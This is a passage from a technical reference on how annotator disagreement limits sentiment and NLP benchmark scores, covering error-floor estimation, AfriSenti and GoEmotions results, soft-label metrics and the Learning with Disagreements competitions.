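3. For each tweet, take the fitted probability of "positive" or "negative", whichever is smaller, and average these numbers.

The result approaches the true floor as the number of tweets grows, provided that the score puts the tweets in the right order. Calibration, meaning that the probabilities match observed frequencies, isn't enough. Suppose half of the tweets are unanimously positive and half unanimously negative, so the true floor is zero. A score that gives every tweet 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of the tweets are positive, but it produces an estimated floor of 0.50.

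An estimate from a calibrated score is generally the error rate of a classifier that sees only that score. A mediocre score therefore makes the estimated error floor too high and the ceiling too low, whereas the naive estimate errs in the opposite direction. In simulations with no other noise, the calibrated estimates were almost exact as long as the score misordered fewer than 2.5% of pairs. That is a demanding standard for a model that ranks tweets by how many people would find them positive.

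Most of this work covers only two labels. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) reports that Jeong and colleagues have extended the direct method to more. The same paper derives how one popular way of adjusting a model's confidence shifts the estimated floor. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) applies isotonic calibration to other metrics, including the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus average recall. This approach would suit benchmarks like SemEval's, which ranked teams by average recall, if they had only two labels.

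### Learning from the other tweets

Another approach combines a tweet's votes with what is known about the rest of the dataset. Three matching votes probably mean that a tweet is clear if most tweets in the dataset are clear, but they are more likely to be luck if most are divided. Statisticians express this background knowledge as a prior, a distribution over the label shares a tweet might have, chosen before looking at its votes.

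Suppose that everybody agrees on half of the tweets, some positive and some negative in equal numbers, and that people are split 50/50 on the other half. The ceiling is 0.75. All three votes match on every clear tweet and on a quarter of the divided ones, so of the unanimous tweets, 80% are clear. Their average largest share is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, not 1. A two-to-one vote can only come from a divided tweet, so its largest share is 0.50, not 0.67. Unanimous votes make up 62.5% of the total, and the corrected estimate is

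$$0.625 \times 0.90 + 0.375 \times 0.50 = 0.75,$$

which is exactly right. The naive estimate would be 0.875.

In practice the builder has to learn the prior from the votes, and three votes per tweet may not be enough. Suppose that in a second dataset people split 85/15 on every tweet, favouring "positive" on half of them and "negative" on the rest. This dataset would produce the same 62.5% unanimous and 37.5% two-to-one votes as the first, but its ceiling is 0.85. Collecting more tweets with three votes each could not distinguish the two datasets. Five votes per tweet would make the difference obvious, because 31% of tweets in the first dataset would get three-to-two votes, against 16% in the second.

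Evidence from natural language inference suggests that the wording of a text is little help in estimating disagreement when votes are few. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, looked for words such as "not", "every" and "most" in the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI. These words might cause disagreement because they change which conclusions a sentence supports. Sorting the items into four classes by the words they contained explained 3 to 4% of the variation in disagreement between items, and a model with 20 such features explained 5% on items it hadn't seen.

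Choi calls this an "item-level ceiling", but it limits how well grammar can predict disagreement, not how well a model can score. ChaosNLI contains only low-agreement items from these two benchmarks, and grammar might explain more of the disagreement across items with a full range of agreement. Still, a prior that relied on features like these would provide very little information about an individual sentence.

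### One classifier, with 24 points of room or none

Inoshita tested how much the choice of method matters on the online comments in GoEmotions, which have 3.4 votes each on average, about as few as in a typical tweet dataset. Inoshita merged the labels into seven classes for most of the analysis, and also into four broad sentiment classes. The paper's "ceiling" is what this reference calls the error floor, so its numbers are error rates.

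The naive method gives the lowest floor of the three basic methods. The second uses a prior fitted to the whole dataset, which can mix several types of comment, such as near-unanimous and divided ones. The third, a general-purpose method called NSB after its three inventors, tends to overstate the floor when votes are few. Inoshita also ran a version, adapted from disagreement deconvolution, that first tries to remove careless votes by estimating how often each annotator answered without regard to the text.

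| | Seven classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive floor, after removing estimated noise | 0.197 | 0.179 |
| Naive floor | 0.258 | 0.227 |
| Floor from fitted prior | 0.379 | – |
| NSB floor | 0.391 | 0.328 |
| Error of a public classifier | 0.388 | 0.350 |

For four classes, the fitted prior gave a result outside the range between the naive and NSB floors, and Inoshita didn't rely on it.

Dividing the floor by the classifier's error gives the share of its errors that no model could avoid. Inoshita split each comment's annotators into two groups so that the votes that set the floor were separate from those that scored the classifier. With seven classes, the lowest floor was 0.150, which makes 39% of the errors unavoidable and leaves 24 points to gain. Across both sets of classes, the share was as low as 38% by this method, about 52% by the naive method without noise removal, and between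 90% and 103% by the other two. A share above 100% is impossible, because it would mean that the classifier beats the best possible model. Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimated floor is too high or that the classifier has been exposed to the test labels.

Inoshita accepted only claims that held for both sets of classes and at the most cautious end of every estimate. The one claim that met this standard was that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. The lowest value across several noise-removal settings and several ways of splitting the annotators was 0.34.

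That lower limit is probably much too low. In Inoshita's simulation of comments with realistic vote counts, the noise-removal step estimated an average noise rate of 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212, and a floor of 0.216 when the true floor was 0.373. The division also removes careless votes from the floor but not from the classifier's error. A model scored against one random annotator will sometimes be compared with a careless one, and no model can avoid those errors either, so the unavoidable share looks smaller than it is.

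In a second simulation, Inoshita applied each method to 100 generated datasets with seven classes and a known floor of 0.261.

| Average error in the estimated floor | 3 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.072 | −0.044 |
| Fitted prior | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| NSB | +0.064 | +0.040 |

The true floor was between the naive and NSB estimates in all 100 datasets. The fitted prior did very well in the simulation, but Inoshita drew the simulated label shares from the same family of distributions that the method assumes, and real comments may not fit it. If the naive floor for GoEmotions is too low by about as much as in the simulation, the true floor is around 0.33 and about 85% of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. This is a rough guess, because the naive estimate's error depends on how many comments are closely divided.

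Inoshita compared four more classifiers against the same seven-class floors.

| Classifier | Error | Unavoidable share, lowest estimate | Unavoidable share, fitted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 0.382 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.386 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa (the classifier above) | 0.388 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| BERT, second version | 0.419 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown eight examples | 0.526 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

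Three of the classifiers have nearly the same error, although one is much larger than the others. Inoshita reads this as a sign that a bigger model doesn't get past the limit. But all four classifiers in the BERT family learned from GoEmotions labels, so they could share weaknesses from that data. The only other model, GPT-4o-mini, is a small language model from 2024 and is now far behind the best models.

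### Offensiveness, irony and the effect of more votes

The methods gave closer estimates on three other datasets, which all have more votes per text. The offensiveness data are the 10,753 tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues.

| Task | Votes per text | Classifier's error | Lowest floor | Unavoidable share: lowest, fitted prior, NSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 5 | 0.332 | 0.137 | 0.41, 0.64, 0.62 |
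| Irony | 4.7 | 0.388 | 0.139 | 0.36, 0.67, 0.60 |
| Emotion (BRIGHTER) | 8.5 | 0.275 | 0.116 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.54 |

Some of the narrowing has other causes. Offensiveness and irony have only two labels, which makes the shares easier to estimate. Inoshita used the English part of BRIGHTER, a multilingual emotion dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, so no noise-removal step reduced the lowest estimate. The classifiers were also trained on other datasets, so their errors are larger than those of a model trained for the task, which makes the shares too small.

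Irony first looked harder than offensiveness, with a naive floor of 0.206 compared with 0.173, but the floors were almost equal after noise removal. Inoshita concludes that much of the disagreement about irony is annotation noise. That may be right, but the method overestimated noise in the simulation with GoEmotions' vote counts, and an annotator who often misses irony would look much like one who isn't paying attention.

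When Inoshita treated each GoEmotions label as a separate yes-or-no question, neutral had by far the highest floor, at 0.218. Approval was next at 0.083, and grief was at 0.003. Rare labels have low floors partly because answering "no" every time is nearly always right. But the gap between neutral and the other labels also fits with tweet annotation, where most disagreements are about whether a tweet is neutral.

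### How many votes are enough?

The answer depends on what the votes are used for. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) drew random subsets of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item and trained a language model to predict the label shares in each subset. The table shows the improvement over training on majority labels, as a percentage of the improvement from using all 100 votes.

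| Votes per item | Matching the label shares | Ranking items by ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten votes are nearly enough to match the vote shares, but telling ambiguous items from clear ones takes 20 to 50. The model could also learn from thousands of other items, so a researcher working from the votes alone would need more. The entropy of three votes on an item had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes. On a related question, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how far annotators split into opposing camps improve little after 20 votes per item.

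A ceiling is an average over many tweets, so the estimate for each tweet can be rough, but its error must still be small because the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out. Twenty votes on each of 500 random tweets would be a reasonable minimum. If a quarter of the tweets are evenly split between two labels and the rest are clear, the naive estimate will be too high by about 0.02. Having only 500 tweets adds an uncertainty of about 0.03, according to the formula from Ishida and colleagues. At the rate Nie and colleagues paid, these 10,000 votes would cost about $500, and the rest of the benchmark could keep its three or five votes per tweet.

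Spreading the same 10,000 votes over 2,000 tweets would halve the uncertainty from sampling tweets, but the naive estimate would be too high by about 0.05. A benchmark builder who has five votes per tweet and can't collect more should publish both the naive and the held-out estimates. With three votes per tweet, the range calculated from pairwise agreement is about as much as the data can support without assumptions about how divided tweets usually are.

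## When scores stop rising, has the ceiling been reached?

Benchmark scores often rise for a while and then level off. Annotator disagreement can cause this, but so can a lack of training data, weaknesses shared by the competing models, or models that handle the language poorly. Researchers can start to separate these causes by comparing the scores with how much the annotators agree.

### Agreement and scores in African languages

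*AfriSenti*, a collection of more than 110,000 tweets, reports annotator agreement for 13 of its 14 languages. In most languages, three native speakers voted on each tweet, the majority label became the gold label, and the builders discarded tweets on which all three disagreed. In Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, two people voted and a more experienced third person chose the gold label. In Algerian Arabic, two more people voted when sarcasm had caused a disagreement, and the builders dropped the tweet if there was still no agreed label.

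The paper is unclear about two numbers that matter for the comparison. A table of baseline scores is captioned "accuracy", but the text calls the same scores F1. They are almost certainly F1, because *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) reuses one model's twelve scores as the baseline in a ranking by weighted F1. Like macro-F1, weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class, but it gives common classes more weight. It is usually close to accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 tweets, accuracy was 0.75, weighted F1 was 0.744 and macro-F1 was 0.707.

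The paper also doesn't report how many labels went into its free-marginal kappa. The headings "3-way" and "2-way" above the kappas must count annotators, not labels, because the "2-way" languages are exactly the three with two annotators. With three labels, Hausa's kappa of 0.66 means that two annotators agreed on 77% of tweets. With five, it means 73%. For Algerian Arabic the figures are 61% and 53%.

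The table assumes three labels and covers the eleven languages that have both training data and a kappa. "Best baseline" is the highest score among the seven models that the dataset's builders tested, and "best team" is the highest among the 29 teams that competed in all twelve languages with training data.

| Language | Training tweets | Kappa | Two annotators match (%) | Best baseline | Best team |
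|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 14,173 | 0.66 | 77 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
| Igbo | 10,193 | 0.61 | 74 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Yorùbá | 8,523 | 0.65 | 77 | 74.1 | 80.2 |
| Amharic | 5,985 | 0.47 | 65 | 61.8 | 78.4 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,584 | 0.62 | 75 | 58.3 | 64.8 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5,122 | 0.60 | 73 | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| Twi | 3,482 | 0.51 | 67 | 65.2 | 68.3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,303 | 0.43 | 62 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
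| Mozambican Portuguese | 3,064 | 0.50 | 67 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,652 | 0.41 | 61 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| Xitsonga | 805 | 0.50 | 67 | 53.8 | 60.7 |

The best team scored higher than the annotators' agreement in nine of the eleven languages. The ceiling is at least as high as pairwise agreement, and usually higher when models are scored against majority labels, so the team may not have reached it.

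Across these languages, the best team's score has a correlation of only 0.34 with kappa, compared with 0.76 with the logarithm of the number of training tweets. Eleven languages are too few to make either number precise, and Xitsonga has a large influence on the second, but the amount of training data seems to explain more of the variation in scores than annotator agreement does.

### What else holds a score down

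Moroccan Arabic has the second-lowest score in the table and the third-highest kappa. Algerian Arabic has the lowest kappa and fewer than a third as many training tweets, yet its best baseline is 11 points higher. The writing system may be part of the reason. The Moroccan tweets are in both Arabic and Latin letters, while the Algerian ones are only in Arabic letters, which the models would have seen much more often in other Arabic text. The Algerian test may also be easier because of the extra round of votes and because tweets that stayed unresolved were discarded. The accuracy ceiling for Moroccan Arabic should be at least 75%, so a score of 64.8 leaves about ten points or more that disagreement can't explain.

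Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa, was missing from the pre-training data of all seven baseline models. One of them, AfroXLMR-large, scored 47.3 in Xitsonga. NLNDE, the team that won the competition overall, started from the same model but continued its pre-training on general text in the target language and on the competition's tweets, and scored 60.7. The labels were the same, so the model was holding the baseline's score down by at least 13 points. Part of the improvement could be luck, since the test set has only 255 tweets and a score near 55 has a margin of error of about six points either way.

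Salahudeen, Lawan and colleagues (2023) scored 81.0 in Hausa and 50.3 in Xitsonga, and in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* they attribute low scores to small training sets. Their other results fit this explanation less well, since they scored 70.6 in Kinyarwanda with about 3,300 training tweets but 58.5 in Moroccan Arabic with about 5,600.

Amharic scores also seemed to level off, with 20 of the 29 teams between 54 and 70. But one team scored 78.4, six points more than the next, so annotator disagreement (a kappa of 0.47) had not set a ceiling at 70. The benchmark's builders took the Amharic training tweets from an earlier project and collected a new test set, so many teams may have struggled with a mismatch between the two rather than with inconsistent labels.

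The Hausa results are the hardest to interpret. Nine teams scored between 80.8 and 82.6, and the best baseline reached 80.7. The ceiling is at least 77%, and would be about 98% against majority labels if all Hausa tweets were equally hard. A score of 82 could therefore be at the ceiling or 16 points below it. The top teams all started from pre-trained language models, and several used the same one, so their similar scores are weak evidence that nothing better is possible.

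The AfriSenti release includes every individual vote, which allows a better check of whether a model has reached the ceiling. A model close to the ceiling should make most of its errors on tweets where the votes split two to one, because three independent annotators rarely all choose an unpopular label unless opinion on the tweet is very divided. A model that often mislabels unanimous tweets probably still has room to improve.

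### Large language models on the same kind of tweets

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023, since revised to include newer models) compared models that only receive instructions with models trained on the labelled data. Its sentiment score combines AfriSenti with a set of Nigerian film reviews. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 68.0, each with the best of five prompts. AfroXLMR, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on the labelled data, scored 72.1, so the similar scores of the two larger models did not mark the ceiling.

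Fine-tuning can improve a model's grasp of the language and teach it how these particular annotators distinguish neutral from the other labels, and these two effects are hard to separate. A model that only receives instructions has to guess where the annotators draw that line. The prompted models also date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

More recently, Abdulmumin and colleagues tested three fine-tuned encoders and two large language models on Setswana tweets, using the three main labels. Encoders are models that process text but don't generate it.

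| Model | Setting | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-base | fine-tuned | 53.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 | no examples | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3 | a few examples | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5 | no examples | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | a few examples | 62.2 | 62.5 |

This time the language models did better than the fine-tuned models, which were trained on only about 2,800 tweets. A model that always answered "neutral" would get about 43% right.

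Annotator disagreement can't explain GPT-5's accuracy of 62.5%. The students' kappa of 0.76 implies a ceiling of at least 84% for three labels, more than 20 points higher. That kappa may be too high if the three students conferred, but even on tweets they labelled more than a day apart, two of them agreed about 77% of the time.

The annotation rules might explain some of it. The students had to label factual reports of bad events neutral, and a model that hasn't been given this rule will probably label many of them negative. GPT-5's gain from a few examples fits this explanation, but it amounts to only about 17 of roughly 345 test tweets, in a single run with fixed prompts. Gemini 3 gained nothing from the examples.

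Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.896 on the Nepali benchmark, but the test set excluded sentences on which annotators disagreed. Comparing that score with the Setswana result would not separate the effects of model, language and filtering.

### Why good models look alike

Disagreement affects scores well below the ceiling as well, because it makes the differences between models look smaller. Suppose there are two labels, a model gives the true label on a share *a* of the tweets, and a share *e* of the gold labels are flipped at random. The model scores a point if it is right and the label is intact, or if it is wrong and the label is flipped. Its measured accuracy is

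$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

With two classes, if a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a true difference of 2 points becomes 1.4. With *K* classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the factor is 1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1), so with three classes the same difference becomes 1.55.

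A smaller difference takes a larger test set to detect. Suppose both models label the same tweets and give different answers on a share *d* of them. With two labels, exactly one model gets each of those tweets right, whatever the gold label says. For an 80% chance of detecting a measured difference *g* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tweets needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(d - g^2)}{g^2}.$$

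For a true difference of 2 points between models that disagree on 10% of tweets, this gives:

| Wrong gold labels | Measured difference | Tweets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | 1,950 |
| 5% | 1.8 points | 2,410 |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 3,050 |
| 15% | 1.4 points | 3,990 |
| 25% | 1.0 point | 7,830 |

Wrong labels at a rate of 15% roughly double the test set needed to rank two models. A benchmark builder could instead collect three votes per tweet. If each annotator is wrong 15% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time, and 2,530 tweets are enough instead of 3,990. But that takes about 7,600 votes, compared with 3,990 for single votes. If new tweets are cheap and the only goal is to rank two models, one vote on each of many tweets is better. However, single votes don't show how much people disagree, so the builder can't use them to estimate the ceiling.

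The Xitsonga test has 255 tweets. The two highest team scores on it were 60.67 and 60.32, a difference equivalent to about one tweet.

Random label flips are a convenient assumption, but real errors are often worse. When annotators all make the same mistake, the benchmark can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose 10% of tweets are sarcastic complaints that the annotators took for praise. Model A understands all of these and gets 90% of the other tweets right. Model B misreads all of them, as the annotators did, and gets 88% of the others right. A's true accuracy is 0.91 and B's is 0.79, but on the benchmark A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.89. A larger test set labeled the same way would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

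### Scores above the ceiling

No model can have an expected score above the true ceiling, so when a measured score exceeds an estimate of the ceiling, the estimate is the first thing to suspect. It may be the annotators' agreement rate, which is only a lower bound on the ceiling. It may also be for the wrong scoring protocol, such as a single random vote when the benchmark uses majority labels, or it may count careless votes that the gold labels have mostly filtered out. On the online comments in GoEmotions, one classifier scored slightly above the ceiling estimated by one method and far below the ceiling estimated by another.

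Chance can also put a score above the ceiling. If the ceiling on a 255-tweet test is 0.80, a perfect model would score 0.84 or more about 5% of the time. The top score on a leaderboard is more likely to exceed the ceiling this way because it is the highest of many scores, each affected by chance.

A model may also have seen the test labels during training. If it has memorized the labels of a share *r* of the test tweets and has accuracy *s* on the rest, it scores *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*. A model with a real accuracy of 0.70 reaches 0.80 by memorizing a third of the labels. The AfriSenti data have been public since 2023, and Ojo and colleagues warn that companies disclose too little about their training data to tell whether a good score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the test. Scoring the model on new tweets, labeled by the same annotators after its training has ended, would help distinguish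 the two. If the new tweets are similar to the old ones and the score falls sharply, the model probably saw the old labels during training.

Finally, a model may have learned the habits of one group of annotators. A model fine-tuned on the three Setswana students' labels, for example, could score above a ceiling estimated for Setswana speakers in general. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geva and colleagues that found such annotator-specific biases in language datasets. If a dataset records who cast each vote, researchers can test for this by training on some people's votes and scoring against someone else's. The size of the drop in score suggests how much of the original score came from annotators' habits.

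### Experts who agree and models that don't

On tweet sentiment, models often match people better than people match each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found the opposite when it tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

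Ten researchers rated 135 proposals that another AI model had written, with four people on each. They first scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched the others' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards, but it was 68% among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

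Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The 77% comes from comparing the confident researcher's preference in 85 of these pairs with the scores of others who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. In most pairs the two proposals answered different questions, so the comparison often had to use one person's score for the first and another person's score for the second. Baig and colleagues think this slightly understates the real agreement, because people use a five-point scale differently.

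The 77% measures agreement, so it estimates a lower bound on the ceiling if the experts judged independently. If every pair also has one truly better proposal and every expert is equally likely to be wrong, 77% agreement implies that each expert is wrong about 13% of the time. By the formula for flipped labels, Fable 5's 60% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 64%, compared with 87% for the experts. Under these assumptions, disagreement in the labels makes the gap between Fable 5 and the experts look smaller than it is.

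Baig and colleagues found specific weaknesses that could explain the low scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

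A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had made a serious attempt. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the paper's schedule, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might have changed the experts' preferences as well as the models', so it isn't obvious that the gap would have narrowed.

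With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 tries. All but one of the 19 models fell inside that range, and Fable 5 was at its upper edge. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that the best got at least 55 pairs (60%) right. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was given more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same pairs, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

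The gap between 60% and 77% would be about 2.5 times its standard error if all the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because proposals recur. If the repetition means the 92 pairs carry only as much information as about 50 independent ones, the gap is just within what chance could produce.

The set is also far too small to rank the models, whose scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. Distinguishing a model with a true score of 55% from one with a true score of 60% would take more than 1,200 pairs, even if the two models disagreed on only 40% of them.

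## What can a benchmark report besides one score against one label?

A model that calls the exam tweet positive gets full credit if the gold label is positive and none if it isn't. Neither result shows that half the readers read the tweet differently, or whether the model could have predicted the disagreement. Benchmark builders who have kept the individual votes can report more. Some options need only those votes, while others require new votes or repeat labeling.

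### Scoring against label shares

A soft label is a gold target that keeps the proportions of the votes. Three votes for positive, one for neutral and one for negative become 60/20/20. The model has to give a probability for each label, and the benchmark measures how far these are from the target. The usual penalty is cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_k s_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where *sₖ* is the share of votes for label *k* and *pₖ* is the model's probability for it.

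Two simpler measures directly compare the probabilities in the two distributions. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines Manhattan distance as the sum of the absolute differences and the soft Brier score as the sum of the squared differences. Neither accounts for "negative" being further from "positive" than "neutral" is. Wasserstein distance does, because it is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, and *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines work as the probability moved times the distance it moves.

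The table shows scores for four predictions for the exam tweet, measured against its true 50/30/20 split. Wasserstein distance counts negative to neutral as one step and neutral to positive as another.

| Positive / neutral / negative | Cross-entropy (bits) | Manhattan | Soft Brier | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
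| 90 / 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 55 / 45 / 0 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Accuracy scores all four predictions the same, since "positive" leads in each. Cross-entropy ranks the last one worst because it gives zero probability to a label that a fifth of readers choose, while the other measures prefer it to the overconfident 90/5/5. A single zero like this can ruin a model's average cross-entropy over thousands of tweets. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results, and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance behave more intuitively, at least with two labels.

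Cross-entropy scores from datasets with different amounts of disagreement aren't comparable, because the lowest possible score rises with the entropy of the votes. Subtracting the entropy solves this and leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for an exact match and 0.07 for the 60/30/10 prediction.

### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Researchers have tried these measures in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). The first, in 2021, drew few entries. In the second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) ranked 30 teams by cross-entropy on four datasets of offensive or abusive language, three of them made up of tweets.

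On tweets about Brexit, which of two teams did better depended on the measure. One team got an F1 of 84.2, the same as always choosing the more common label, and a cross-entropy of 0.391. The other got a higher F1, 86.5, but a worse cross-entropy, 1.018, so its system was probably too sure of its answers. On the items that divided annotators most, the leading systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time. That is close to chance, but the gold labels on such items are also close to chance.

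*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which dropped cross-entropy and asked systems to predict the soft label in one task and each named annotator's vote in the other. The table compares two of the fifteen teams that took part with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and the measures differ between rows.

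| Dataset | Soft labels: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Individual votes: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, nine languages | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Paraphrases, scale of −5 to 5 | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Sentence inference | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

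Opt-ICL, the overall winner, is a large language model that is given many examples of an annotator's earlier labels before it predicts a new one. twinhter is a smaller model trained on pairs of texts and annotators. Both systems, and the one in second place, predict individual votes first and calculate the soft labels from those.

The irony data are the closest to tweet sentiment. They consist of short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit with about five votes each. With two labels, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means the winner's estimate of the share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Opt-ICL was also the only system to predict individual votes significantly better than the baseline, but it was wrong on 29% of them.

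The gains were much larger on paraphrases and inference. For both tasks, the same four people labeled all 500 items and explained each label in writing, and the best systems used these explanations. A written explanation can reveal the label, and tweet annotators rarely provide one. All annotators in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well systems predict new annotators' labels.

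### Noise and errors in soft labels

Soft labels from a few votes are noisy. On an item where the population splits 70/30, a model that predicts exactly 70/30 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the soft labels of five random voters. The irony winner's 0.422 may therefore be much closer to the best possible result than it looks.

With few votes, Manhattan distance can give a wrong answer a better score than the right one. Suppose three people vote on the exam tweet. A model that answers with the true shares, 50/30/20, has an expected distance of 0.66, but one that answers 67/33/0 has 0.65, so a model can score better by predicting that nobody reads the tweet as negative. With the soft Brier score, the true label shares always have the lowest expected penalty. The same is true of cross-entropy, provided no prediction is exactly zero.

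Benchmark builders can reduce the noise by collecting more votes on a sample of tweets. With 100 votes, the exact answer for the exam tweet is off by only about 0.11 on average. At the rate Nie and colleagues paid, 100 votes on each of 200 tweets would cost about $1,000. A model trained on soft labels should also be tested on votes from annotators outside its training data. Kohli retrained models on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them against the votes of the other 20, and the conclusions held.

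A second objection is that soft labels preserve annotators' errors. If 10% of votes are random clicks, a tweet that everybody reads as positive gets shares of 93/3/3, and a model that is rightly certain of this loses points. The exam tweet's shares barely move, from 50/30/20 to 48/30/21. A majority vote would have removed nearly all of these errors. The 2025 competition had this problem in its inference data, which came from the first round of VariErr, so systems earned credit for predicting some labels that the annotators later withdrew.

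A low average distance can also make a model that hedges look better than it is. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model that predicts close to 0.5 everywhere does well on contested items, because the votes there are close to even. It addresses this by also reporting the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement, which gives no credit to a model that hedges equally on every tweet.

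### Predicting each annotator's vote

A model can predict each annotator's vote instead of the proportions. *Dealing with Disagreements* compares three ways of doing this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people labeled for hate speech, with about three people labeling each post. An ensemble trains a separate model for each annotator. A multi-label model is a single network with one output per annotator, and a multi-task model gives each annotator a separate final layer on top of a shared network. Each method then takes a majority vote of its predicted labels, so it can be compared with a standard model trained on majority labels.

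| Model | F1 against majority labels | F1 against individual votes | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The ensemble is slow, and it is weak because some annotators labeled too few posts to train a model. The multi-task design beat the standard model with little extra computation, but it had no clear advantage on GoEmotions, where it scored higher on two of six emotions and the ranges largely overlapped. Its clearer benefit was a better measure of uncertainty. Disagreement among its predicted annotators tended to match disagreement among the real ones more closely than a standard model's uncertainty did. The variance among the predicted votes, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was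 wrong.

To help with annotators who labeled little, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group people who vote alike:

1. For each pair of annotators, compute Cohen's kappa on the texts both of them labeled.
2. Turn high agreement into short distances and sort the annotators into clusters, usually three.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster, with an extra annotator to break ties.
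4. Train a model to predict the label of each cluster, and combine its predictions by majority vote.

In the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one of the eleven annotators cast 7,982 votes and another cast only 676. Clustering put the eleven into groups of three, three and five. If only three people labeled a dataset, each person is a separate cluster.

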